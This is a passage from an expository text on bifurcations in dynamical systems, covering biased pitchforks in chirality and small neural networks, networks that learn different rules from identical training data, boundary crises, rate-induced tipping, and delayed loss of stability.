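where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Kondepudi and Prigogine (2015), in *Dissipative Structures*, a chapter of their thermodynamics textbook, give the same formula with the chemical constants included, and state that it holds for any system that breaks a twofold symmetry.

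A slower passage increases the effect of the bias because steady pushes add up in proportion to time, whereas random ones partly cancel and their sum grows only as the square root of time. If $h$ is a tenth of $\sigma$ and both are very small, the system takes the favored branch 57% of the time at $\gamma = 1$, 72% at $\gamma = 0.01$ and 97% at $\gamma = 0.0001$. Because the effect depends on the fourth root of $\gamma$, a bias half as strong needs a passage 16 times slower to have the same effect.

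The weak nuclear force is not symmetric between left and right, and Kondepudi and Prigogine cite an estimate that it makes the production rates of a molecule's two mirror-image forms differ by about one part in $10^{17}$. Brandenburg puts the random imbalance in a mole of molecules much higher, at about one part in $10^{12}$. Kondepudi and Nelson (1985), in *Weak neutral currents and the origin of biomolecular chirality*, calculated that the force could still determine which form dominates over about 15,000 years, and Kondepudi, in *Selection of Molecular Chirality by Extremely Weak Chiral Interactions*, put the probability of this at about 98%. The calculation assumes that the early Earth had suitable chemistry, but Kondepudi and Prigogine acknowledge that no experiment shows how self-amplifying reactions with the required properties could have arisen there.

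In *Sensitivity of asymmetric rate-dependent critical systems to initial conditions*, Nené, Rivington and Zaikin (2018) simulated the biased pitchfork as a model of how a cell chooses between two fates, with 1,000 runs for each condition. The bias had less influence when $r$ moved through the critical region faster, which supports the more general claim about speed. For most noise levels and biases, moving $r$ through this region also selected the favored branch more reliably than starting from the same state with $r$ already at its final value.

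A small initial excess of one form determines the outcome less reliably than a steady bias does. Silva-Dias and Weber (2026), in *How Fluctuations Control Chiral Symmetry Breaking in Reacting Mixtures of Chiral Molecules*, studied a version of Frank's model that is already past the bifurcation. Without noise, an initial concentration difference of $10^{-6}$ determines which form dominates. With a finite number of molecules, random fluctuations can cause the initially scarcer form to dominate instead. If the two forms destroy each other only weakly, the dominant form can even change later.

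### A network with two weights

A very small neural network also has an exact pitchfork. Let the network multiply its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$, and train it to return the input unchanged. The loss is

$$L = \tfrac12(ab-1)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a^2+b^2).$$

The first term penalizes errors. The second, called weight decay or $L_2$ regularization, penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Gradient descent with very small steps follows

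$$\dot a = b(1-ab) - \lambda a, \qquad \dot b = a(1-ab) - \lambda b.$$

These equations imply that $a^2 - b^2$ shrinks as $e^{-2\lambda t}$, so the weights become equal or opposite. (*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) describes the same balancing between the layers of deeper linear networks.) Opposite weights shrink toward zero. On the line $a = b = w$, the rule is

$$\dot w = (1-\lambda)w - w^3,$$

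which is the supercritical pitchfork with $r = 1 - \lambda$. When $\lambda$ is above 1, both weights decay to zero and so does the output. As $\lambda$ falls below 1, zero becomes unstable and two solutions appear, with both weights at $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ or both at $-\sqrt{1-\lambda}$. At $\lambda = 0.75$, for example, the weights are both 0.5 or both $-0.5$.

Either pair multiplies every input by 0.25, so the choice between them has no consequences, and the network's output has only one new target. On the same line, the product $m = ab$ follows $\dot m = 2(1-\lambda)m - 2m^2$, which is the equation of a transcritical bifurcation. The system therefore has a choice of effective goals in its weights but not in its output.

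Weight decay also changes the number of solutions. With $\lambda = 0$, every point on the curve $ab = 1$ is a solution, while any positive $\lambda$ below 1 leaves only two. This is a simple case of the main conclusion of *How regularization affects the critical points in linear networks* (Taghvaei, Kim and Mehta, 2017), that an arbitrarily small amount of regularization can fundamentally change the set of critical points.

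When matrices replace the two weights, the network has a threshold for each independent pattern in the data. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) reports an experiment with two 5-by-5 matrices and patterns of strength 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Increasing $\lambda$ removed the weaker patterns first. In that paper's scaling of the loss, a pattern of strength $d$ disappears at $\lambda = 2d$, so the thresholds run from 0.4 to 2.

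A third weight changes the type of bifurcation. If the network computes $abc$ and all three weights equal $w$, the rule becomes $\dot w = -\lambda w + w^2 - w^5$. Zero is now stable for every positive $\lambda$, and the useful solution vanishes in a saddle-node at $\lambda \approx 0.47$, where $w$ is still 0.63. Reducing $\lambda$ again does not bring the network back from zero. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) finds this saddle-node in deep linear networks generally and reports that it also occurs in nonlinear ones. Flipping the signs of any two weights still leaves the three-weight network's output unchanged, but no symmetry turns $w$ into $-w$ along the line of equal weights, so there is no pitchfork there.

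In nonlinear networks, the relevant symmetry may be only approximate. *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold* (2026) analyzes two-layer networks as their activation function changes gradually from linear to nonlinear. It finds a bifurcation close to a pitchfork for functions shaped like tanh, which curve equally in both directions around zero. Direct computation at widths from 3 to 100 agrees with the theory.

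### Rules that agree only on the training data

The choice matters when two solutions fit the training data equally well but behave differently on other data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) created this situation deliberately in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to accept or reject strings of parentheses. A string satisfies the counting rule if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that no parenthesis close before it has opened. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so both rules fit the labels equally well.

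The researchers used 18 combinations of depth, number of attention heads and weight decay. For each combination, they trained 15 networks that differed only in random seed, with five sets of initial weights and three orderings of the data. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind they were trained on. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is badly nested. Most networks either accepted nearly all these strings or rejected most of them. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending partly on the random seed.

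Other tasks give similar results. To turn "The dog that can bark will sleep" into a question, a network has to move "will" to the front, but in simpler sentences the rule "move the first auxiliary verb" gives the same answer. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), McCoy and colleagues trained networks on this task, changing only the random seed between runs. For one architecture, the share of test questions with the correct first word ranged from 0.17 to 0.90. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), image models started from identical pretrained weights and differed only in the order of their training examples. In two of the configurations, most of the five runs generalized well to unfamiliar images, while one or two did much worse.

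Equal training scores show that the counting and nesting solutions have the same loss, but the loss around them may still differ, as two valleys with floors at the same height can have different widths and slopes. Equal scores are therefore not enough to establish a pitchfork in which the seed is the tiny push that selects a branch. Exact symmetry is a much stronger condition. It requires a transformation of the weights that exchanges the two rules and preserves the training dynamics everywhere, as flipping both signs does in the two-weight network. No such transformation is evident between counting and nesting.

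The results of Li and colleagues are also evidence against exact symmetry. If the rules were mirror images and the initial weights favored neither, networks would learn each rule about half the time in every setting. Instead, weight decay made counting more common in networks with one or three layers and nesting more common in those with two. All the one-layer networks with weight decay learned to count. Some one-layer networks without it followed neither rule on the unfamiliar strings and classified them by their first symbol alone.

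A split between runs also does not require a bifurcation during training. Both rules may be attractors from the start, and the seed may place a network in one basin or the other. Some runs do not settle. Qin and colleagues, in *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), trained language models on the question task and found that with some seeds, accuracy on unfamiliar sentences kept oscillating while performance on familiar ones stayed steady. To demonstrate a pitchfork, an experimenter would have to vary a parameter and find the value at which a single solution loses stability and two mirror-image ones emerge from it.

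## Attractors destroyed by collision with their basin boundary

Cycles and chaotic attractors can vanish in a *global bifurcation*, in which they collide with another set of states. This collision may not be detectable from the eigenvalues of any equilibrium.

### A cycle that meets a saddle point

A *saddle point* is an equilibrium that attracts states along some directions and repels them along others, as a mountain pass does for a ball. The system

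$$\dot x = -x + 2y + x^2, \qquad \dot y = (2-\alpha)x - y - 3x^2 + \tfrac32 xy$$

has a saddle point at the origin, with eigenvalues 1 and −3 when $\alpha = 0$. For small positive $\alpha$ it has two attractors, a cycle to the right of the origin and an equilibrium near $(-3,-6)$. The trajectories that run into the saddle form the border between the two basins.

As $\alpha$ falls, the cycle approaches the saddle, and at $\alpha = 0$ it touches the saddle and becomes a *homoclinic orbit*, a trajectory that leaves the saddle and returns to it. This orbit follows the curve $y^2 = x^2(1-x)$ and takes infinitely long to complete. For negative $\alpha$ the cycle does not exist. A state that starts where the cycle used to be soon passes the saddle on the other side and settles near $(-3,-6)$. *Phase-space structure of two-dimensional excitable localized structures* describes this *homoclinic bifurcation*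 as opening an "exit slit" in the region the cycle used to occupy.

The period lengthens before the collision because motion near an equilibrium is slow. A state that passes the saddle at a small distance $\delta$ moves away from it as $\delta e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the positive eigenvalue, so the passage takes about $\frac1\lambda \ln\frac1\delta$. Since $\delta$ is proportional to $\alpha$, each tenfold reduction in $\alpha$ adds $\ln 10/\lambda$ to the period, or 2.3 units in this example. The period is about 6.5 at $\alpha = 0.01$, 8.8 at 0.001 and 11.1 at 0.0001. *Excitability mediated by localized structures* reports the same logarithmic growth in simulations of an oscillating spot of light in an optical cavity.

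Recovery from small disturbances speeds up at the same time. In a system with two variables, the average trace of the Jacobian along the cycle sets how fast nearby states return to it. The trace at the saddle is −2, and the system spends a growing share of each cycle near the saddle. The rate of return therefore rises from about 0.8 at $\alpha = 0.01$ to 1.3 at 0.0001, and tends to 2. An observer who measured only this rate would conclude that the cycle was becoming more stable.

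### The boundary crisis in the logistic map

Grebogi, Ott and Yorke (1982) investigated why the chaotic region of a simple quadratic map can suddenly widen or disappear. They then showed that such changes can result when a chaotic attractor collides with an unstable periodic orbit, and called these collisions *crises* (Grebogi, Ott and Yorke, 1983). In a *boundary crisis*, the unstable orbit lies on the boundary of the attractor's basin, and the collision destroys the attractor.

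The logistic map, a standard model of population growth, shows each step:

$$x_{t+1} = r x_t(1-x_t).$$

For $r$ slightly below 4, a state that starts between 0 and 1 stays there, while a state outside that interval diverges to minus infinity. The basin boundary therefore consists of 0, which is an unstable fixed point, and 1, which the map sends to 0. The map's maximum on the interval is $r/4$, at $x = 1/2$. At $r = 3.99$ this maximum is 0.9975, which is 0.0025 below the boundary point at 1, and the map sends it to 0.010, the lowest point in the attractor.

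At $r = 4$ the margin is zero, and the chaotic attractor fills the whole interval, including the unstable point at 0. For any larger $r$, states close to 1/2 land above 1, and the next step makes them negative. At $r = 4.01$, a state starting at 1/2 moves to 1.0025, −0.010, −0.041, −0.17, −0.80, −5.7 and then −155.

The states near 1/2 therefore act as a gap in the old attractor. A typical chaotic orbit visits every part of the interval, so it eventually lands in the gap. The orbits that never land there start from a set of points with total length zero. Scholarpedia's *Crises* describes the attractor as "leaky" and calls the motion before the escape a *chaotic transient*.

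### How long a transient lasts

The mean survival time depends on the width of the gap and on how often orbits visit it. A state escapes if $rx(1-x) > 1$, which holds within an interval centered on 1/2 of width

$$w = \sqrt{1-\frac4r}.$$

At $r = 4$, the density of visits to $x$ is $1/\bigl(\pi\sqrt{x(1-x)}\bigr)$, which equals $2/\pi$ at the midpoint. The density is nearly the same when $r$ is slightly larger, so the chance of landing in the gap at any step is about $2w/\pi$. The mean survival time is the reciprocal of this chance:

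$$\langle\tau\rangle \approx \frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{\frac{r}{r-4}} \approx \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{r-4}}.$$

At $r = 4.01$, the gap is 0.050 wide and the mean survival time is about 31 steps. At $r = 4.0001$, which is 100 times closer to the crisis, the gap is 0.0050 wide and the mean is about 314 steps, only ten times longer. The gap's width is proportional to $\sqrt{r-4}$ because the graph of the map is a parabola. Its peak rises above 1 by $(r-4)/4$, and the curve falls away from the peak as the square of the horizontal distance. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) obtains the same exponent by expanding a map around its point of escape.

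Because the chance of escape is nearly the same at every step, survival times follow an exponential distribution. At $r = 4.0001$, about 4% of orbits last more than 1,000 steps. These orbits last another 314 steps on average, so a long record of normal behavior does not mean that the system is safer or that escape is overdue.

The exponent differs from one half in some systems. *From quasiperiodicity to high-dimensional chaos without intermediate low-dimensional chaos* (2009) reports an exponent of 1.53 ± 0.06 at a boundary crisis. With that exponent, the mean transient would be more than 1,000 times longer at a point 100 times closer to the crisis. Grebogi, Ott and Yorke (1985) analyzed "super-persistent" transients, which lengthen faster than any power law. Scholarpedia gives their mean lifetime as proportional to $\exp\bigl(\kappa/|p-p_c|^{1/2}\bigr)$, where $p_c$ is the critical parameter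 value. If $\kappa = 1$, this factor is about 22,000 at a distance of 0.01 and about $10^{43}$ at a distance of 0.0001. Nobody could observe the end of such a transient, so for most purposes the system can be treated as if the attractor still existed.

### Why recovery rates may give no warning

The fixed points of the logistic map barely change at the crisis. The multiplier is $r$ at the fixed point 0 and $2-r$ at the other fixed point, $1 - 1/r$. As $r$ rises from 3.99 to 4.01, the second multiplier goes from −1.99 to −2.01. Both points remain unstable, and neither multiplier has a modulus near the critical value of one.

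Recovery is also hard to measure on the chaotic attractor itself, because neighboring states on it move apart on average. Tantet, Lucarini and Dijkstra (2017), in *Resonances in a Chaotic Attractor Crisis of the Lorenz Flow*, studied a three-variable model of convection whose chaotic attractor disappears when a parameter $\rho$ falls below about 24.06. The average rates at which neighboring states separate or converge hardly changed near this value, and correlations along an undisturbed trajectory did not take longer to fade.

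A warning did appear in simulations of 6.4 billion very short trajectories from starting points spread across the state space. Convergence *toward* the attractor slowed as the crisis approached. An undisturbed trajectory on the attractor contains no information about this convergence. In a more complex climate model, however, *Crisis of the Chaotic Attractor of a Climate Model* (2015) found that correlations faded more slowly near a crisis, even without disturbances, but cautioned against expecting this in general.

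Ecological models can also shift without the usual warnings. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes a 2010 study in which Hastings and Wysham simulated a three-species food chain across six connected habitat patches. With little random variation in the environment, all three species persisted in a chaotic attractor. A slight increase in this variation drove the top predator extinct, and the other populations switched to a regular cycle. Each population's variance and skewness, two standard early-warning statistics, did not change as the threshold approached.

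This is good evidence that an abrupt shift need not change those two statistics, but it is a less clear example of a boundary crisis than the logistic map. Hastings and Wysham increased the strength of the noise, so the shift could also have been noise-induced tipping. Boettiger and colleagues also cite a 2003 model by Schreiber in which the trend before a crisis looks harmless. The prey population fluctuates less as predation intensifies, then goes extinct.

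Other studies have found warning signals in similar models. Evers, Borsboom and colleagues (2024), in *Early warning signals of complex critical transitions in deterministic dynamics*, note that Carpenter and Brock detected strong signals in a model much like Hastings and Wysham's by looking at the pattern across all the patches together. Evers and colleagues also found that a boundary crisis was easy to anticipate in their own model of four competing species. They compared runs in which competition gradually intensified with runs in which it stayed constant. The height of the largest peak in the power spectrum, which measures how strongly each frequency contributes to the fluctuations, separated the two almost perfectly.

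That signal came from changes in the shape and speed of the oscillations, which became more extreme as competition grew stronger. An attractor need not change in this way before a collision, and Evers and colleagues found no indicator that always moved in the same direction. Their method also needs a baseline recorded under constant conditions.

### Measuring the distance to the boundary

The distance between an attractor and the edge of its basin is a more direct measurement, because it must reach zero at a boundary crisis. In the logistic map, the distance at the upper edge decreases linearly as $1 - r/4$, so measurements at two values of $r$ would be enough to predict the crisis at $r = 4$. The size of the basin would not help predict the crisis, because the basin is the whole interval from 0 to 1 until the crisis and then disappears at once.

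*Emergence of spatio-temporal dynamics from exact coherent solutions in pipe flow* (2015) tests this measurement on patches of chaotic motion in simulated pipe flow. The parameter is the Reynolds number, which rises as the flow becomes faster or less viscous. Extrapolating the distance between the chaotic attractor and its basin boundary to zero gave a critical value of 1,545, as did extrapolating from the lifetimes of transients beyond the crisis.

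The boundary is much harder to locate when a system has many variables. Börner, Mehling and colleagues (2025), in *Global stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation*, did so in a climate model with about 100,000 variables, using a method called *edge tracking*. They began with two states, one leading to a strong Atlantic circulation and the other to a weak one. By testing intermediate states, they found two very similar states that still led to different outcomes. They ran the model from both until the simulations separated, then searched between them for a new pair and repeated the process. The successive pairs followed the basin boundary and led to an *edge state*, an unstable pattern of motion within the boundary. In this model, the edge state was an oscillation with a period of about 118 years.

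Edge tracking requires setting every variable at will and running the system repeatedly from nearly identical states, which is possible in a simulation but not in the ocean. The lengthening period before a homoclinic bifurcation is easier to observe, since it requires only a record of the oscillation, but it gives little warning. In the two-variable example, the period grows by only about 70% as $\alpha$ moves 99% of the way from 0.01 to zero. The period also lengthens when a saddle-node bifurcation is about to create equilibria on the cycle, but *Computational Bifurcation Analysis* (2024) explains that it then grows at a different rate, which can help distinguish the two bifurcations.

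### Normal behavior after the attractor has gone

At a carbon dioxide concentration of 360 parts per million, the climate model of Börner and colleagues has attractors with strong and weak circulation. They held the concentration at 460 parts per million and started a run from the strong state at 360. The circulation stayed relatively strong for about 1,300 years, then oscillated widely and collapsed after 2,700. Of 11 other runs started from nearly identical states, some collapsed within 400 to 500 years, others took more than 6,000, and two had not collapsed when the simulations ended after 7,000 years. Some collapses were abrupt and had no visible warning.

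Börner and colleagues infer that the strong state and the edge state merged in a boundary crisis somewhere between 360 and 460 parts per million. The regions of the two states were separate at 360, but at 460 trajectories moved back and forth between them. The researchers take this as evidence against another possible explanation for the first run's collapse, that the strong attractor still existed but its basin boundary had shifted, leaving the starting state outside the basin. It is unknown whether the real Atlantic has a boundary crisis, and they caution that the model's simplifications may exaggerate the behavior.

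A system can therefore lose its attractor long before its behavior changes. At $r = 4.0001$, an observer who watches the logistic map for 100 steps has a 73% chance of seeing no departure from the former attractor. If departures occur at a constant rate, 1,000 steps without one rule out mean lifetimes below about 330 steps at the 95% confidence level, but do not establish that an attractor exists. Running 100 independent copies for 1,000 steps each without a departure would raise that limit to about 33,000 steps.

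The delay also leaves time to reverse the change. Lowering $r$ below 4 while the state is still between 0 and 1 restores an attractor whose basin already contains the state. Once the state has passed through the gap and landed above 1, lowering $r$ does not bring it back.

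## Moving parameters, failure to track and delayed departure

Bifurcation diagrams treat the parameter as fixed. When the parameter changes over time, a system can fail to follow an attractor that exists at every parameter value. It can also remain near an equilibrium long after that equilibrium has become unstable, or linger where an attractor has just vanished.

### An attractor that moves too fast

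Ashwin and colleagues illustrate rate-induced tipping with a system that has one state variable $x$ and a steadily rising parameter $\lambda$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (x+\lambda)^2 - \mu, \qquad \lambda = rt.$$

For constant $\mu > 0$ and any fixed $\lambda$, the system has a stable equilibrium at $x = -\lambda - \sqrt\mu$ and an unstable one at $x = -\lambda + \sqrt\mu$. Changing $\lambda$ moves both by the same amount, so they never meet. The eigenvalue at the stable equilibrium is $-2\sqrt\mu$ for every $\lambda$.

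When $\lambda$ rises at rate $r$, both equilibria move left at speed $r$. Let $y = x + \lambda$ be the state's position in a frame that moves with them. Then

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y^2 - (\mu - r).$$

If $r$ is below $\mu$, the state settles at $y = -\sqrt{\mu - r}$, a constant distance behind the stable equilibrium at $y = -\sqrt\mu$. With $\mu = 1$, it lags by 0.29 at $r = 0.5$, by 0.5 at $r = 0.75$ and by 0.9 at $r = 0.99$. At $r = \mu$, the system has a saddle-node bifurcation in the moving frame. At any higher rate, the state falls further behind and then diverges to infinity.

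The reason is that the state can approach the attractor only at a limited speed. At a fixed $\lambda$, a state between the two equilibria moves toward the stable one at speed $\mu - y^2$, which reaches its maximum, $\mu$, halfway between them. An attractor that recedes faster than $\mu$ outruns every state behind it. A state that starts beyond the halfway point has a lower critical rate, $\mu - y_0^2$, where $y_0$ is its starting position. With $\mu = 1$ and $y_0 = 0.6$, the critical rate is 0.64.

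Extrapolating from measurements of small disturbances would overestimate the safe rate here. If the pull kept growing in proportion to the distance, as it does close to the attractor, the lag would be $r/(2\sqrt\mu)$, and the state would reach the unstable equilibrium only at $r = 4\mu$. The true critical rate is a quarter of that, because the pull weakens beyond the halfway point between the attractor and the unstable equilibrium.

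### Changes that come to an end

Most real changes stop at some point. Suppose that $\mu = 1$, that the state starts at the stable equilibrium, and that $\lambda$ rises at a constant rate by a total of $D$. The system tips if $y$ has passed 1, the unstable equilibrium, by the time $\lambda$ stops. The critical rate then satisfies

$$D = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{r-1}}\,\arctan\frac{1}{\sqrt{r-1}}.$$

| Total change in $\lambda$ | Critical rate |
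|---|---|
| 2 or less | none |
| 3 | 2.16 |
| 6 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1.08 |
| unlimited | 1 |

A small enough change does not cause tipping at any speed, because the attractor's old position is still inside its new basin. For larger changes, the critical rate depends on both the size of the change and the system.

In *Rate-Induced Tipping*, Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin (2023) develop a general theory for parameter changes that level off. One of their examples is a type of nerve cell that fires if the voltage rises quickly but adapts if it rises slowly, even to a very high level. They prove that a system follows a moving stable equilibrium if the change is slow enough. At a critical rate, the state typically ends up at an edge state instead of the old attractor or a new one. Edge states are unstable, and Börner and colleagues located one in their ocean model. The unstable equilibrium at $y = 1$ in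 the earlier example is also an edge state.

Tipping can be irreversible, meaning the system settles into a different attractor. In systems with at least two variables, it can also be reversible, meaning the state makes a large excursion and then returns. Comparing only the starting and final states would miss the excursion.

Wieczorek and colleagues also note that a parameter can cause tipping while changing much more slowly than the system recovers from disturbances. Tipping depends on how fast the attractor moves, and a small parameter change can move it a long way. In the tilted valley of the earlier sections, the ball lags behind the floor by roughly the rate of tilting divided by the square of the eigenvalue. The eigenvalue weakens from $-2$ at $h = 0$ to $-0.19$ at $h = -0.38$, so the same rate of tilting produces a lag about 110 times as large.

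### What tests at fixed settings can rule out

In the example with constant $\mu$, tests at different fixed values of $\lambda$ would all show one attractor, with the same recovery speed and the same distance to its basin boundary. The system's effective goal moves with $\lambda$ without weakening, but if $\lambda$ changes fast enough, the system can no longer reach it.

A more demanding test is to check whether every position the attractor has occupied lies in the attractor's basin at all later settings. *On Conditions for Rate-induced Tipping in Multi-Dimensional Dynamical Systems* (Kiers and Jones, 2018) shows that if the system has a single state variable, passing this test rules out rate-induced tipping at every speed, because a lagging state is always somewhere the attractor has already been. It also shows that, with any number of variables, if an earlier position of the attractor lies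 in a different attractor's basin at a later setting, some timetable for the same parameter change causes tipping.

A system with two or more variables can pass the test and still tip, because a state that is catching up with its attractor can swing around it and reach places where the attractor has never been. Kiers and Jones construct a two-variable example. They also give a stricter condition that rules out tipping in any number of dimensions, but acknowledge that it is hard to verify in concrete cases. *Monotone* systems are an exception, because comparing the positions of the equilibria is enough.

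Kiers and Jones applied the theory to the three-variable convection model that Tantet and colleagues studied, but at lower values of its parameter $\rho$. For every $\rho$ from 15 to 23, the model has two stable equilibria that are mirror images of each other. Kiers and Jones raised $\rho$ from 15 to 23 along a smooth curve. The system followed its original equilibrium when their rate parameter was 13, but moved to the mirror-image equilibrium when the rate parameter was 15.

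### Several critical rates for one change

As in phase-induced tipping, timing matters if the moving attractor is a cycle. In an example from Alkhayuon and Ashwin (2018), *Rate-induced tipping from periodic attractors*, all trajectories follow the moving cycle at a rate of 0.1, and all escape at 0.2. At 0.1344 some escape and others do not, an outcome they call *partial tipping*. One successful trial at that rate would therefore not show that the change is safe, since the next trial might begin at a different point in the cycle.

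The dependence on rate can be much more complicated. In *Fractals in rate-induced tipping*, Wang, Zheng and Altmann (2026) moved the stable fixed point of a simple map by the same amount at different rates. The state always followed the fixed point at rates below about 0.771 and always escaped at rates above about 1.073. Between these values, the outcome switched between the two infinitely often as the rate increased. Raising the rate from 0.96243528753 by one part in a billion reversed the outcome.

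This happens because the basin boundary at the final setting is a *fractal*, a set with structure at every scale. A state that falls behind can land among the strands of this boundary, where it moves chaotically before rejoining the attractor or leaving for good. A slight change in the rate alters where the state lands, and the chaotic motion magnifies the difference. The switching does not occur if the boundary is smooth. In both cases, the fixed point remains stable throughout the change.

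Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in two standard systems, the Hénon map and a forced pendulum. In the pendulum, outcomes were mixed for rates from about 0.04 to 13.2. In the Hénon map, the critical rates formed a set of dimension 0.657, so controlling the rate ten times more precisely reduces the share of rates with an uncertain outcome by a factor of only about 2.2.

In such a range, a slower change is not necessarily safer, and a successful trial at one rate is little evidence about a neighboring rate. The theorems guarantee that sufficiently slow changes are safe, but an experimenter who does not know the equations still has to find out what rate is slow enough.

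### Delayed loss of stability

A slow change can be misleading in another way. When a parameter passes through a pitchfork, the state can stay near the old equilibrium long after it has become unstable. Let

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = px - x^3, \qquad p = \varepsilon t,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the speed of the passage. While $x$ is small, the cubic term is negligible. A state that is at $x_0$ when the parameter is $p_0$ then follows

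$$x = x_0 \exp\left(\frac{p^2 - p_0^2}{2\varepsilon}\right).$$

Suppose that $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and that the state is at 0.1 when $p = -1$. The displacement shrinks as long as $p$ is negative, reaching about $2\times10^{-23}$ at $p = 0$. It grows once $p$ is positive, but the growth first has to undo the earlier contraction, so the displacement is still below $10^{-5}$ at $p = 0.9$. It returns to 0.1 only at about $p = 1$, and the state then moves quickly to the stable equilibrium at $\sqrt p$.

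The speed $\varepsilon$ does not affect where this happens. A slower passage gives the displacement more time to grow after the critical point, but also more time to shrink before it, so the state still regains its original distance at $p = -p_0$. If the eigenvalue is not proportional to time, the same balance applies to its integral, as *Beyond the Fokker-Planck equation* explains. Experimenters have observed the delay in lasers and in a rotating pendulum, according to *Pathwise description of dynamic pitchfork bifurcations with additive noise*.

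The delay can make a soft loss of stability look like a hard one. By the time the state leaves zero, the new equilibrium is about 1 away, so the state jumps. If $p$ then falls again, the state follows $\sqrt p$ back to near zero. The upward and downward sweeps trace different curves, which looks like hysteresis, even though 0 and $\sqrt p$ are never both stable at the same value of $p$.

### Why the delay is more robust at a Hopf point

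The pitchfork delay depends on the old equilibrium staying exactly where it is. Berglund (1999), in *Dynamic bifurcations*, notes that the delay at a Hopf bifurcation has no such requirement. A small calculation shows why. A moving equilibrium has much the same effect as a steady push, such as the bias that chooses between the branches of a pitchfork. Near a Hopf point, a complex number $z$ can represent the displacement in the two critical directions. With a constant push $h$ and eigenvalues $p \pm i\omega$, it follows

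$$\frac{dz}{dt} = (p + i\omega)z + h, \qquad p = \varepsilon t.$$

The total effect of the push over the whole passage, apart from the growth factor $e^{p^2/2\varepsilon}$ and a rotation, is

$$h\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\varepsilon s^2/2 - i\omega s}\,ds = h\sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{\varepsilon}}\;e^{-\omega^2/2\varepsilon}.$$

Without rotation ($\omega = 0$), the result is the same as for the biased pitchfork. With rotation, the state turns while the direction of the push stays fixed, so the push's effects at successive times almost cancel. For $\omega = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this cancellation reduces the total effect by a factor of about $5\times10^{21}$.

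What remains still grows, and it becomes noticeable when $p$ approaches $\omega$, which limits the delay. With $\omega = 1$, a state that reaches the equilibrium at $p = -0.5$ leaves near $p = 0.5$, but one that reaches it at $p = -3$ leaves near 1 rather than 3. Mathematicians call this limit the *buffer point*. In *On Maximal Delay of Stability Loss for Dynamical Bifurcations*, Neishtadt (2026) proves that, in general, nearly all states that arrive before one threshold leave close to another. The two thresholds depend on where an eigenvalue would reach zero if time could take complex values. In the example above, the eigenvalue reaches zero at $p = \pm i\omega$.

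The delay is certain only if the rule of change is *analytic*, meaning that a power series represents it exactly near every point. Neishtadt notes that some systems whose rules are infinitely differentiable but not analytic have no lasting delay. The state leaves within a parameter interval that shrinks to the bifurcation point as the parameter changes more slowly.

### How noise shortens the delay

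Random disturbances prevent the displacement from shrinking to $10^{-23}$, so they end the delay earlier. For the pitchfork, *Beyond the Fokker-Planck equation* distinguishes three levels of noise. If the noise strength $\sigma$ is exponentially small in $1/\varepsilon$, the full delay can survive. With moderate noise, the delay in $p$ is roughly

$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon\ln(1/\sigma)}.$$

If $\sigma$ is larger than about $\sqrt\varepsilon$, the state wanders widely around the critical point and may cross from one side to the other several times before it settles, so there is no clear moment of departure.

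With moderate noise, a slower sweep shortens the delay, as expected. For $\sigma = 10^{-6}$, the formula gives a delay of about 0.5 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and about 0.05 at $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. The delay depends on the noise only through the square root of a logarithm, so even a large reduction in noise lengthens it only modestly. An experimenter can also use the relation to estimate the noise, by repeating the sweep more and more slowly until the delay disappears.

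Rounding errors can shorten the delay in computer simulations, even when no noise is deliberately added. In *Slow passage through a Hopf-like bifurcation in piecewise linear systems* (2021), the theoretical maximum delay did not depend on $\varepsilon$, but limited numerical precision made the simulated delay shrink as $\varepsilon$ decreased.

### The shorter delay at a fold

At a fold, the old equilibrium disappears, so there is no unstable equilibrium for the state to stay near. The departure is still not immediate. Close to the fold, the rule is

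$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \varepsilon t + x^2,$$

with the fold at $t = 0$. Measuring $x$ in units of $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ and time in units of $\varepsilon^{-1/3}$ removes $\varepsilon$ from the equation. One solution in these units therefore describes every speed. The state is at $-0.73\,\varepsilon^{1/3}$ when the equilibrium vanishes, and it runs away when the parameter $p = \varepsilon t$ reaches

$$p \approx 2.34\,\varepsilon^{2/3}.$$

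The departure occurs at a parameter distance of 0.023 past the fold when $\varepsilon = 0.001$, and 0.00023 when $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$. Making the sweep 1,000 times slower therefore brings the departure 100 times closer to the fold, but makes the delay in time ten times longer, from about 23 units to about 234.

This allows a brief overshoot. *Beyond the Fokker-Planck equation* shows that in a valley that tilts back and forth, the hollow can vanish and reappear without the ball leaving, provided the tilt exceeds its critical value by no more than an amount proportional to the speed of the cycle. So if a parameter crosses its critical value in a record and the state stays put, there may still be a real fold at that value.

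### Ghosts

The state can also linger if the parameter stops just past the fold. The normal form is then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \beta + x^2,$$

where $\beta$ is a small positive number that measures the distance past the fold. There is no equilibrium, but the state moves very slowly near $x = 0$, where its speed is only $\beta$. This slow region is the *ghost* of the vanished attractor. The time the state takes to pass through it is

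$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{dx}{\beta + x^2} = \frac{\pi}{\sqrt\beta},$$

which is 31 units at $\beta = 0.01$ and 314 at $\beta = 0.0001$. The state spends half of this time within $\sqrt\beta$ of the center. At $\beta = 0.01$ it takes 16 units to cross a stretch only 0.2 wide.

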